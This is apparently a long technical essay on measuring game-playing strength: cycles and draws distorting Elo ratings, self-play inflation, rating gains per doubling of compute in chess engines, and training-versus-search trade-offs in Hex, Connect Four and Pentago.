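| C–A and A–B | 2000 | 1809 | 2191 |

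With the schedule in the second row, A is rated 382 points above C, even though C would beat A three times in four if they met. The rating gap between two players can depend on the schedule even when the players have a clear ranking. In the example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 leads player 3 by 452 points if those two never meet, but by 70 if players 2 and 3 never meet.

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that each schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, provided it connects all the players. This makes the fault hard to notice, because the ratings settle whether or not they mean anything. Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure that compares the cyclic part of the results with the part that a rating can express. The measure needs results for every pair of players, and in their simulations the estimates took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle. Most rating lists have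 far fewer games per pair, and many pairs who have never played each other.

Cycles also occur among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and picked out three that other researchers had already found to form a cycle. Two were versions of AlphaGo: one relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, from a different developer.

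| Match | Actual score of the first program | Elo forecast | Forecast with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, in which each player has a rating R and two further numbers, x and y. The gap between A and B becomes

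D = RA − RB + (xA × yB − yA × xB)

and the usual formula turns D into an expected score. The added term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A all at once. For rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are equal and the pairs (x, y) are three evenly spaced points on a circle. The cost is that a program's quality is no longer a single quantity that anyone can plot against time or compute.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show that copies of one player can distort the ratings of others. If two more copies of B join the 75% cycle and everyone plays everyone, A has three opponents it usually beats instead of one. A's rating rises to 72 points above B's and 143 above C's, though C still beats A three times in four. Programs that happen to do well against one engine may similarly get higher ratings on a list that includes many versions of it.

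Their remedy, Nash averaging, uses the table of results to define another game, in which two people each pick a program and receive its result against the other's. The best strategy is a mixture that picks each program with a set probability, and a program's score is its average result against that mixture. Copies of a program split the original's probability, so adding them doesn't change the scores. But if one program beats all the others, the mixture consists of that program alone, and every score becomes a result against the current champion. This is a reasonable way to rank today's programs, but it suits a forty-year series poorly because each new champion would change all the earlier scores.

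How much this affects a chess forecast depends on the level of play at which cycles occur. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are most common at middling strength and become rare towards the best and worst possible play, because strong players have fewer styles that work and very few ways of playing lose to everything. If height stands for strength and width for the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

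Czarnecki and colleagues prove one part of this, that enormous cycles exist. In a long game, each side can use its early moves as a code to identify itself while either can still win. Players who recognise each other's code can then win or lose according to a prearranged list of who beats whom, and that list can form a cycle. The proof gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies for Go. Nobody would play this way in earnest, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary opponents. The evidence for the overall shape comes from tests of nine games, and the researchers report finding it in all nine.

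If they are right, ratings are more reliable among today's best engines than among the middling programs of earlier decades or the half-trained networks used in many experiments. But Zen was strong for its time, so the narrow part of the top must begin some way above its level.

### Draws and the ceiling of perfect play

Near the top of chess, frequent draws shrink the rating gaps between engines. The Stockfish project says that from balanced openings, top engines of similar strength now draw almost all their games, especially when they have more time or better hardware. It gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, which converts to a lead of 60 rating points. Counting only the wins and losses would give a lead of 391 points.

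The lead is small but hardly in doubt. If both engines were equally likely to win each decisive game, one particular engine would win 19 or more of the 21 about once in 9,000 matches. Keeping the same ratio of wins to losses and changing only the share of draws gives these gaps:

| Share of draws | Score of the stronger engine | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.905 | 391 |
| 50% | 0.702 | 149 |
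| 79% | 0.585 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.540 | 28 |
| 99% | 0.504 | 3 |

In every row, the stronger engine wins nine and a half games for each one it loses. A series of engine ratings can therefore flatten because draws have become more common, even if each new engine beats the last by the same ratio of wins to losses as before. Anyone who finds shrinking rating gains per doubling of hardware has to rule this out first.

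Testers widen the gaps again by starting games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. Suppose engine A wins 5% of its games against B from balanced positions and draws the rest, a lead of 17 points. The tester then switches to positions that favour White and has each engine play both sides. When playing White, A wins 90% of its games and B wins 60%, and the rest are draws. A therefore scores 0.95 with White and 0.20 with Black, an average of 0.575, and its lead grows to 53 points even though neither engine has changed.

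The advantage must not be too large, because if White wins every game, both engines score 0.5 and the measured gap between them disappears. The most informative positions are near the border between a draw and a win. Stockfish's evaluation can help identify them, because its developers have scaled it so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent in a fast game. A 50-point gain with such openings is a different amount of improvement from a 50-point gain with balanced ones, so a quoted gain means little unless the reader knows which openings were used.

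Draws may also put a ceiling on ratings. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect player would never lose from the starting position, but it would win only if its opponent made a mistake that turned a draw into a loss. Against an engine that drew half the games and lost the rest, it would score 0.75 and lead by 191 rating points. Its lead would be 35 points against an engine that drew 90% of the games, and 3 or 4 points against one that drew 99%. Once an engine can draw that often against perfect play, no amount of compute can put a successor far ahead of it in direct games.

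No one knows where the ceiling is, because there is no perfect player to test. It would also depend on the other players in the pool. A perfect player that only avoids losing need not set traps, so it might win fewer games against weak opponents than an imperfect engine that does. The ceiling is higher with unbalanced openings, where a small mistake is more likely to change the result. In Go, where draws almost never happen, ratings have more room to grow before this kind of compression begins, although perfect play would still set a limit.

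### Matches between versions of one program

Programmers usually measure an improvement by playing the new version against the old one. Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, does this continually for proposed changes. This is a good way to decide whether a change helps, because the two versions differ in little else.

The same closeness can exaggerate the gain. Two versions of a program share most of their judgement, so they tend to misjudge the same positions, and the new version's improvement decides a large share of the games. Against an unrelated opponent, the improvement has less effect because other differences between the programs also influence the results.

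The AlphaGo results show how large the disagreement can be. The value version beat the policy version by 70% to 30%, a lead of 147 points. But against Zen, the value version scored only 40%, while the policy version won practically every game, which puts the value version more than 500 points behind. A developer who tested AlphaGo versions only against each other would have recorded a sizeable gain and missed a much larger loss. Balduzzi and colleagues chose these programs because they beat one another in a cycle, and the two AlphaGo versions were different configurations rather than successive releases. This is therefore an extreme case, and it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

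A learning program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. Bertrand and colleagues note that the developers of a StarCraft II program ran into this problem and had the program train against all its predecessors.

The usual size of the exaggeration for chess engines does not seem to be well established. We cannot estimate it by comparing the developers' figure for Stockfish 19's gain with Pohl's smaller figure, because Pohl's also comes from games between versions of Stockfish.

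A direct test would be simple but would take many games. The old and new versions would each play the same unrelated engines, and the tester would compare the gain in those games with the gain in a match between the two versions. If the gain in the match were 30 points and a third of it came from self-play, the tester would need to detect a difference of 10 points. With fairly even opponents and draws in four games out of five, measuring that difference with a margin of error of 5 points would take about 11,000 games in each of the three sets. Many experiments on faster hardware also play an engine against a slower copy of itself, so the gains they report are probably larger than the gains against other opponents would be. The size of this effect has yet to be measured.

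## How to measure what faster hardware adds to a game-playing program

The most direct way to measure what faster hardware adds is to play a program against a slower copy of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, includes an exercise in which students run a tournament between two identical copies of a small chess engine called Sunfish, then halve the second copy's thinking time and see how its rating changes. The copies share all their code, so any rating gap beyond chance comes from the difference in thinking time. The result is a gain per doubling, the number of rating points a program gains when its compute, speed or thinking time doubles and everything else stays the same.

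The exercise also includes working out how many games the tournament needs. With a hundred games, the margin of error is up to 68 points either way, which is larger than many of the gains below. A careful experiment therefore takes thousands of games for each doubling.

Experimenters can limit an engine's nodes per move, search depth, clock time or number of processor cores. A node limit means the same thing on any computer, but it ignores how well the engine manages its clock. With a depth limit, the ratio of compute between the two copies changes from move to move, because a ten-ply search takes many more nodes in a crowded position than in a simple one. A time limit is closest to real play, but the result depends on the computer. Some engines also limit which method can be used. In Arsenault and Heinz (1999), a newsgroup exchange, Arsenault notes that the engine Fritz could play such matches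 only with fixed times, not fixed depths.

It is hard to isolate the effect of extra search time because a longer search is more likely to fill the engine's hash table, the block of memory where it stores positions it has already evaluated. The Stockfish project recommends 16 megabytes for ten-second games, 64 for one-minute games and 192 for three-minute games. In its tests, a 16-megabyte table did not measurably lower the engine's rating in one-minute games but lowered it by about 21 points in four-minute games. An experimenter who moved from one to four minutes and kept the small table would understate the gain from the extra time by roughly that much.

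### Why search gives logarithmic returns

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, estimated that a full search examines about 38 times as many positions with each additional ply. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this factor to about six without changing the move the engine chooses. Once the engine finds one good reply to a bad move, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. If the engine tries the best moves first, much of its search tree alternates between plies where it examines every move and plies where it examines only one. The average factor per ply is then about the square root of 38, or 6.2, so the engine can search roughly twice as deep while examining the same number of positions.

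Suppose each ply multiplies the nodes by b and adds r rating points. An engine that searches N nodes reaches a depth of log(N) / log(b), so its rating is r times that depth plus a constant. Doubling the nodes then adds

gain per doubling = r / log2(b)

Chess programmers in the 1980s used r = 200 and b = 6. Since log2(6) is 2.585, the gain is 200 / 2.585, or about 77 points per doubling. A tenfold increase in nodes therefore adds 257 points, so by the power law derived earlier, playing strength grows as the number of nodes to the power 0.64.

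The argument assumes that each extra ply multiplies the computation needed by a constant factor and adds a constant number of rating points. The first assumption follows from the shape of the search tree, but the second is only an observation, and there is reason to doubt that it holds at every depth. Going from 3 plies to 4 lengthens the engine's lookahead by a third, while going from 20 to 21 lengthens it by a twentieth. If later plies add fewer points but still multiply the computation by the same factor, the rating gain from each doubling of speed must fall.

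Both numbers also depend on the engine. In one test search from the starting position, Stockfish 17 needed 6.3 million nodes to reach depth 30 and 41 million to reach depth 40, a factor of only 1.2 per ply. At that rate, doubling its speed adds between three and four plies, compared with about 0.4 for a 1980s machine. Modern engines prune so heavily that each ply takes less computation but also examines fewer lines of play. A points-per-ply figure from one generation of engines therefore doesn't apply to another, though a points-per-doubling figure applies somewhat better.

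### From Belle to Deep Blue

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran the first well-known experiments of this kind around 1980 with Belle, a special-purpose chess machine he built with Joe Condon. He played twenty-game matches between copies of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply copy, which scored 5½ against the 5-ply copy. Those scores convert to rating gaps of 241 and 168 points, with margins of error of up to about 190 and 170, too wide to show whether the gain from each extra ply was steady or shrinking. Thompson then played every pairing of depths from 4 to 9 plies, with twenty games per pairing and 300 games in total.

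*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) summarises the results for Belle as a gain of about 200 points per ply at shallow depths. It calls this "close to 100" points per doubling, although its own factor of six per ply gives 77. The computer scientist Monty Newborn had earlier suggested the round figure of 100. If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by 5.5, 100 points per doubling is about 250 points per ply.

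Belle's gains seemed to taper off beyond 8 plies, but the faster machines that appeared later in the 1980s did not show the same taper. Hitech and Deep Thought, both from Carnegie Mellon University, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues could only guess at the reason. Belle's design may not have suited greater speed, or the newer machines may have done better because they searched promising lines more deeply than others. Either way, some of the taper came from Belle rather than from chess itself, so a curve from one program is weak evidence of how much another will gain from faster hardware.

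The Deep Thought team, most of whom moved to IBM, used the rule to plan a machine that could beat Garry Kasparov. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected a thousandfold increase in speed to add about 800 points, or 80 per doubling. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues were still planning for about a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times Deep Thought's speed, but they also estimated the minimum speed they would need to match Kasparov. Deep Thought had been about 350 points weaker than Kasparov when they played in 1989, and the team added 200 points because he had studied its games. They rounded the 550 points up to three plies, which required a speedup of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would need to search at least 150 million.

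The Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in 1997 averaged 200 million positions a second, far short of the planned billion but just above the estimated minimum. The result fits the estimate closely, but it was not a controlled test of speed because the machine's chess knowledge had also changed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that Kasparov won the 1996 match after finding weaknesses in the machine's play, and that speed alone had apparently not been enough. For the rematch, the team redesigned the chip to hold more chess knowledge. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, worth 77 to 155 points by the rule, but the team worked on knowledge instead.

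Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* charts rating against search depth for Hitech, Deep Thought, Deep Blue's target and Belle at five depths. Only the Belle points show the effect of changing speed alone, because the other machines also had different evaluations and search methods.

A comparison from the 1970s comes closer to a controlled one. The program Chess 4.5 played more than one class, or over 200 points, better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. That is more than 60 points per doubling of speed.

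### The rule of 50 to 70 points

By the time home computers could run strong engines, programmers had settled on a figure lower than Thompson's 100 points per doubling. When a forum user asked in *Computer Chess Strength* (jack512) whether Thompson's figure still held, the programmer Robert Hyatt answered that doubling the time typically gave 50 to 70 points, and that he expected the gain to keep falling. He estimated that an additional ply added about 50 points, and said it often took less than double the time. He thought selective search increased both depth and inaccuracy.

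Peter Österlund made his chess engine about twice as fast by rewriting it from Java into C++. In early tests, it gained much more than the 50 to 70 points expected from doubling the speed. *Elo versus speed* describes the matches he then set up to find out why, with three engines each playing at three different speeds.

Other estimates were lower than the rule. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, discusses this figure from the Swedish rating list and offers a reason it was so far below Thompson's. Thompson's machine played copies of itself, which tends to exaggerate gains, while the Swedish testers played engines on fast computers against a range of engines on slower ones. Nerici guessed that the gain against human opponents would be smaller still. But the 35-point figure is hard to reconcile with the 120 points that the average program gained when the same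 list moved to faster computers in 2008.

Software gains show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke reports that Stockfish 13 led Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests but by only 379 on CCRL's list of many engines. Differences in time limits and openings could account for some of the 252-point gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play. Hippke also found that, in games of 30 seconds or less, eight times the compute added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating, or 63 per doubling, which is within the old rule's range.

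### How the gain falls as compute grows

The rating gain from each doubling of compute shrinks as compute increases, so a single figure per doubling is incomplete. Two long series of self-play matches, each starting from very little compute, show this decline. One repeatedly doubled the nodes per move for Houdini 3, a leading engine in 2013. The other, discussed in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (duncan and Laskos), repeatedly doubled the time per game for Komodo.

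| Doubling | Points gained by Houdini 3, starting at 2,000 nodes per move | Points gained by Komodo, starting at 10 seconds per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 303 | 144 |
| 2nd | 280 | 133 |
| 3rd | 237 | 112 |
| 4th | 208 | 101 |
| 5th | 179 | 93 |
| 6th | 156 | 73 |
| 7th | 136 | 59 |
| 8th | 134 | 51 |
| 9th | 115 | |
| 10th | 93 | |
| 11th | 79 | |

Houdini gained nearly four times as many rating points from its first doubling of compute as from its eleventh. The linear relationship in the ply argument is therefore an approximation that works over a few doublings. Thompson's estimate of 100 points per doubling and Hyatt's of 50 to 70 could both be right for the amounts of compute they had in mind.

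*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, also by Hippke, reports a similar experiment with Stockfish 8. He played the engine against a copy with half its time, then halved both times, and continued down to speeds typical of early home computers. He put the gain at about 300 points per doubling at very small compute, about 70 in the range where engines usually operated, and about 30 after some ten doublings. He later described the 70 as "forum wisdom" that might need revision. Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points per doubling at around one million nodes per move, while Houdini was still gaining 79 on the way to four million, so the compute level at which gains shrink depends on the engine.

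The top of Hippke's curve is its least certain part. His first match, 90 seconds against 45, gave a gain of 14 points from 100 games. Even if four games in five were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so the true gain could be zero or 40. He played up to 1,000 games per step further down the curve. His setup also limited the engine's memory, and he had to recompile the engine for older processors.

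A learned engine shows the same decline. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reached 1,658 points when its neural network chose moves without search, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase, from 10,000 searches to 100,000, added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. Compute was not the only change, because the program also went from examining four lines at a time to sixteen to make better use of its graphics processor. A smaller, weaker network trained to imitate the first gained 176 points from the same increase in search, but the margins of error on its two ratings are nearly 60 points each, too wide to tell whether it gained more.

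Extending such curves to find where the gains reach zero is unreliable. One contributor to the Komodo thread fitted a formula that predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings, with the total never exceeding about 863. But he had built a ceiling into the formula, so it would have predicted one for any data. Kai Laskos also suggested in the thread that doubling would stop helping at around 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale. In 2020 he withdrew his general statements about gains from doubling because they depended on too many conditions of play.

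### What eight threads are worth

Much of the extra speed of modern computers comes from having more processor cores rather than faster ones. An engine uses the extra cores by running several threads, which are streams of calculation that work on the same search at the same time. Threads duplicate some of each other's work, so eight threads help less than one thread running eight times as fast.

The Stockfish project measured the gain from extra threads in short games, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. Eight threads beat one thread with 1,606 wins, 15 losses and 540 draws, a lead of 327 rating points. The eight-thread version then lost by 66 points to a single-thread version that had eight times the time. The project adds the two gaps to get 393 points as the value of eight times the time, and divides 327 by 393 to get an efficiency of 83% for the eight threads.

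The sum assumes that rating gaps can be added across matches. It treats 393 points as the gap between one thread with eight times the time and one thread with the ordinary time, although those two did not play each other in either match. If a direct match gave 360 points, the efficiency would be 91%. The project did play the direct match in longer games, with one minute per side, where eight threads gained 179 points and eight times the time gained 218. These gains give an efficiency of 82% without adding gaps from different matches. The agreement is reassuring, but the margins of error on the two gains leave a range of roughly 73% to 91%.

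The 83% figure also describes rating points rather than speed. In the short games, three doublings added 393 points, or 131 per doubling, so 327 points equals about two and a half doublings. By this estimate, eight threads were equivalent to a single thread 5.6 times as fast, which is 70% of the ideal eight. Forecasters who multiply the speed of one core by 83% of the number of cores would overstate a computer's effective compute.

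A newer method avoids the conversion. The project gives the multi-threaded version more nodes until it scores half the points against the single thread. An even score means equal strength under any rating formula. With 64 threads, the engine needed about twice as many nodes to break even, so its efficiency was about 50%. The loss was smaller in longer searches. Measuring the time to reach a given depth would be quicker than playing games, but *SMP SF Formula*, a forum thread (Uski), warns that this fails for most modern engines, because extra threads change which lines the search covers as well as how fast it covers them.

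The project also measured small speedups, such as those a programmer gets from tidier code. Up to about 5%, each 1% of extra speed added 2.10 points in the short games and 1.43 in the longer ones. A 1% speedup is about a seventieth of a doubling, so these gains equal 146 and 100 points per doubling. Both are higher than the averages across an eightfold increase in time, which were 131 and 73. Diminishing returns produce this pattern, because the gain per doubling is higher at the start of the range than on average across it.

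According to Uski, the one-minute thread matches were played before Stockfish adopted its neural network in 2020, and the speedup data are about as old. They should not be used as estimates of a current engine's gain.

### A limit of search, or more draws

Programmers now report much smaller gains than any of these. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writes that top engines used to gain about 70 points from a doubling and today gain "almost 0". He gives no data or time limit, but he suspects the gain would return if chess had no draws or a longer board. If draws are the cause, deeper search may still be finding better moves without raising the rating.

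Stockfish's tests of two newer versions can be used to check how much extra thinking time adds to a program's strength. The project played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, keeping Stockfish 17's time fixed and giving Stockfish 14 up to eight times as long. Each match had about 72,000 games. The change in the gap in strength between the versions from match to match shows how much the extra time was worth to Stockfish 14.

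The project calculated each gap in two ways, with the ordinary rating formula and by comparing pairs of games played from the same opening with the colours swapped. The second method compares how many pairs each engine wins, counting a 2–0 pair twice. It ignores pairs that end 1–1, so a rising share of draws does not directly shrink the gap. On this scale, a gap of 100 units means a tenfold ratio of won pairs to lost ones.

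| Average gain per doubling for Stockfish 14 | From 10 to 80 seconds | From 60 to 480 seconds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points, balanced openings | 41 | 21 | 48% |
| Rating points, unbalanced openings | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Pair units, balanced openings | 64 | 52 | 19% |
| Pair units, unbalanced openings | 67 | 57 | 15% |

With balanced openings, the rating gain halves when the games get longer, but the gain in pair units falls by less than a fifth. More than half of the decline in rating gain therefore seems to come from draws and the way ratings count them. This is clearest in the final doubling, from 240 to 480 seconds, which added only 12 rating points from balanced openings and 42 from unbalanced ones, but about 50 pair units from either. Blass's "almost 0" is believable for long games from balanced openings, but it does not mean that more search has stopped improving the moves.

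The remaining fall of 15% to 19% could be a real limit of search. This is consistent with another set of tests, using games of about five seconds, in which a 20% advantage in time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. The result was nearly the same with balanced and unbalanced openings. A better program may need less search to find the right move, so extra time would correct fewer mistakes.

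The division between the two causes is still rough. It comes from one pair of related versions over a limited range of times, and another way of treating draws would divide the fall differently. Longer games also don't always narrow rating gaps. In tests of 40,000 games each, Stockfish 9's lead over Stockfish 8 grew from 58 points in ten-second games to 69 in one-minute games.

### What a quoted gain has to name

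The gain for one version of Stockfish ranges from 12 to more than 60 points per doubling in these tests alone, depending on how much time it starts with and which openings the testers choose. Any report of a gain should therefore state the engine and its version, the compute at both ends of the range, and whether the testers changed nodes, time, threads or the computer. It should also state the memory, since a small hash table can hide part of the gain. In duncan and Laskos, Laskos adds to this list the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. Readers also need the number of games or a margin of error to tell a small gain from luck.

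A usable statement would be that Stockfish 14 gained an average of 21 points per doubling of its time from one minute to eight, against Stockfish 17 at one minute, in matches of about 72,000 games from balanced openings. Applying the figure to faster processors also assumes that doubling the speed is worth as much as doubling the time, which is reasonable only if the memory keeps up with the processor.

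## How learning systems gain rating from training and from thinking time

The experiments in the previous section changed only how much an engine could calculate before each move. A program that learns by playing against itself also needs compute during training. Extra compute can therefore be used for a longer training run or for more thinking time per move, and each has its own rating gain per doubling.

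Most such programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests promising moves. A tree search explores those moves, uses the network to evaluate each new position, and concentrates on the lines with good results. The program then plays the move it explored most. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results of games and its suggestions move closer to the moves the search explored most. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network can keep improving by learning from them.

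Most of the compute used in training also goes to thinking about moves, during practice games. In the experiments by Neumann and Gros described below, the program evaluated about 2,000 positions with its network for each one it learned from. Extra training compute can allow more practice games, deeper searches during those games, or a larger network.

### The rating curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

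AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go without any human games. Google DeepMind (2017) graphed its rating over 40 days of training alongside the ratings of two earlier versions. AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, was rated about 3500, and AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against professionals, was rated about 4750. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee within three days and matched AlphaGo Master after 21. *truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's measured rating as 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human. With a 1,500-point gap, the human would score about one point in 5,600 games.

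AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That score sets only a minimum for the rating gap, so the gap must have been calculated partly from games against other players. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in chess looks much smaller. Its 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses convert to 100 rating points.

Neumann and Gros point out that the training curves of both programs end in long stretches with little improvement. The curves flatten partly because the graph's horizontal axis shows days. A program that gains the same number of points from every doubling of training gains as much between days 1 and 2 as between days 20 and 40, so its curve flattens. But the network may also have learned all it could, or the program may have been approaching perfect play. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs networks of many sizes and a game in which perfect play is known.

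### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones used every size from 3×3 to 9×9 and trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies at intervals during training, which gave him about 2,800 players. Each pair played 1,024 games, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million.

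Jones anchored his ratings by setting perfect play to zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. He could do this because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best players scored evenly against MoHex over 128 games, which places them within about 60 points of perfect play.

In each training run, the rating followed an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of random play, rising, and then levelling off. Jones took the best rating any network reached with each amount of compute. This frontier was also S-shaped on every board, and he fitted it with a flat line, a sloping line and another flat line at zero. The sloping line rose 510 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, which he rounds to 500.

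The fit gives all seven boards the same slope, but most of the evidence for a straight line comes from the larger boards. In Jones's fit, the sloping part for the 9×9 board covers about 1,860 points, over 3.6 tenfold increases in compute. For the 3×3 board it covers only 240 points, over less than half of one tenfold increase.

Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the 9×9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as the 3×3 board. Fits from small boards predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones included more sizes. He writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per board size, but his fitted parameters give 270. The lower figure agrees better with the gap of about 2,000 points that he reports for the 9×9 board.

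The plateau at zero comes from the game itself. Jones left out the usual rule that offsets the advantage of moving first, so two perfect players would each win whenever they started and would split the points evenly. A system therefore cannot score better than even against a perfect player, however much compute it uses.

Jones worried that cycles among his players might have distorted the slope, so he rated them again using only games against one top player. The curves had the same shape but were noisier, and the slope rose to 600. Each player had 64,000 games, but a player 2,000 points behind wins only about one game in 100,000, so the weakest players' ratings were imprecise. The check supports a straight middle section but leaves the slope uncertain by perhaps 100 points.

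### Why two thirds is a natural benchmark

Jones sums up the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. That win rate corresponds to a slope of 400, but a slope of 500 gives 70%.

Jones compares the result to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n / (n + m). This is Zermelo's formula with the number of draws as the playing strength. Jones speculates that training might give each player a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins, but he accepts that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

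*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same rule holds for any task where someone makes repeated independent attempts and keeps the best. If ties are impossible, ten times as many attempts add exactly 400 points. The paper compares this rate with the gains of four AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps. On 14 open-ended programming and research problems, several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in the text they processed, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than 400. At that stage, starting again and keeping the best result would have helped more than continuing.

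The benchmark applies less directly to Hex, because a player can't try several moves and keep the one that wins. Still, a slope of 500 means that training improved Jones's players somewhat more than extra draws from the same pool would have.

### Exchanging training for thinking time

All of these players searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes for some of his 9×9 players. More search raised a player's rating along another S-shaped curve. He compared combinations of training and search that produced the same rating, and found that a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the thinking compute to reach that rating.

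If both effects are on the straight sections of their curves, this exchange rate also gives a slope for thinking time. Increasing thinking time fifteenfold adds the same 500 points as increasing training tenfold, so a tenfold increase in thinking time adds about 425 points, or 128 per doubling.

Whether extra compute is better used for training or for thinking depends on how much the program will play, because training is done once and thinking is repeated at every move. Training ten times as much takes an additional nine times the original training compute and cuts the compute needed for thinking by fourteen fifteenths. The extra training therefore saves as much compute as it uses if the program would otherwise use about ten times its original training compute on playing. For a single match, more thinking usually takes less compute than more training.

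Jones had expected thinking to take much less compute than training for the same gain in rating, and was surprised that one could so easily be exchanged for the other. He suggests that thinking only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

The experiment covered a narrow range, since two exchanges reduce a 512-node search to about two nodes and a search needs at least one. The gains from thinking also shrink in longer searches, as they did for the self-taught chess program in the previous section. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the rating formula doesn't force this levelling off, since ratings have no built-in maximum. But perfect play does limit ratings on a small Hex board, so the experiment cannot show where the gains would stop in chess or Go.

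### Comparing Hex with the chess record

In the earlier power law, the power is the slope divided by 400, so Jones's slope of 500 for Hex gives a power of 1.25. A regression on historical chess programs, which the next section explains, gives a power of about 0.6. Ten times the compute would therefore multiply playing strength by 18 in Hex but by only 4 in chess.

The Hex figure describes training compute with the search held at 64 nodes, while the chess figure describes the compute programs used to choose their moves. The estimated thinking slope of 425, a power of about 1.06, is more comparable to the chess figure, but it comes from tiny searches, where gains are largest.

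The players also differ. Jones used one learning method and picked the best network for each amount of compute. The chess programs came from many authors over several decades, and their software improved along with their hardware. Draws compress chess ratings, but Hex has no draws. Jones's players were also closely related, which may exaggerate the rating gaps between them. The figures 1.25 and 0.6 therefore don't show that learning uses compute better than search does, or that extra compute helps more in Hex than in chess.

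### Network size in Connect Four and Pentago

The power also varies widely among learning programs. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. Their networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and they repeated each training run six times. They kept nearly all of their software's default settings so that tuning for one game would not affect the comparison.

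When every network trained for a long time, playing strength was proportional to the number of adjustable values in the network raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network ten times as large was rated about 350 points higher. When Neumann and Gros took the best player for each amount of training compute, strength was proportional to compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games. This slope of 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 66 per doubling, is less than half of Jones's.

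The best network size follows from the two laws. Strength grows as size to the power 0.88 and, when the network is the best size for the compute, as compute to the power 0.55. The best size must therefore grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large, and the rest of the compute goes to more practice. The measured sizes fitted this prediction well. For a fixed amount of compute, it was also best to stop training well before the network had learned all it could.

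Both laws held until the players came close to perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks were within 10 points of a program that solves the game exactly. Neumann and Gros also used that solver to check whether games between closely related programs had distorted the ratings. They weakened the solver to varying degrees by adding random moves, then rated the learning programs only on games against these weaker versions. The exponent for network size barely changed, so self-play does not seem to have exaggerated it, although the weakened solvers were also closely related to one another.

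Neumann and Gros could not explain why the power for Hex was more than twice as high. They suggest that the cause may be a difference between the games, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width. The power also depends on how the programs play their rated games. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the players chose moves in Connect Four (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024), the slope for network size changed, even in a range where the players were just as likely to choose the best move.

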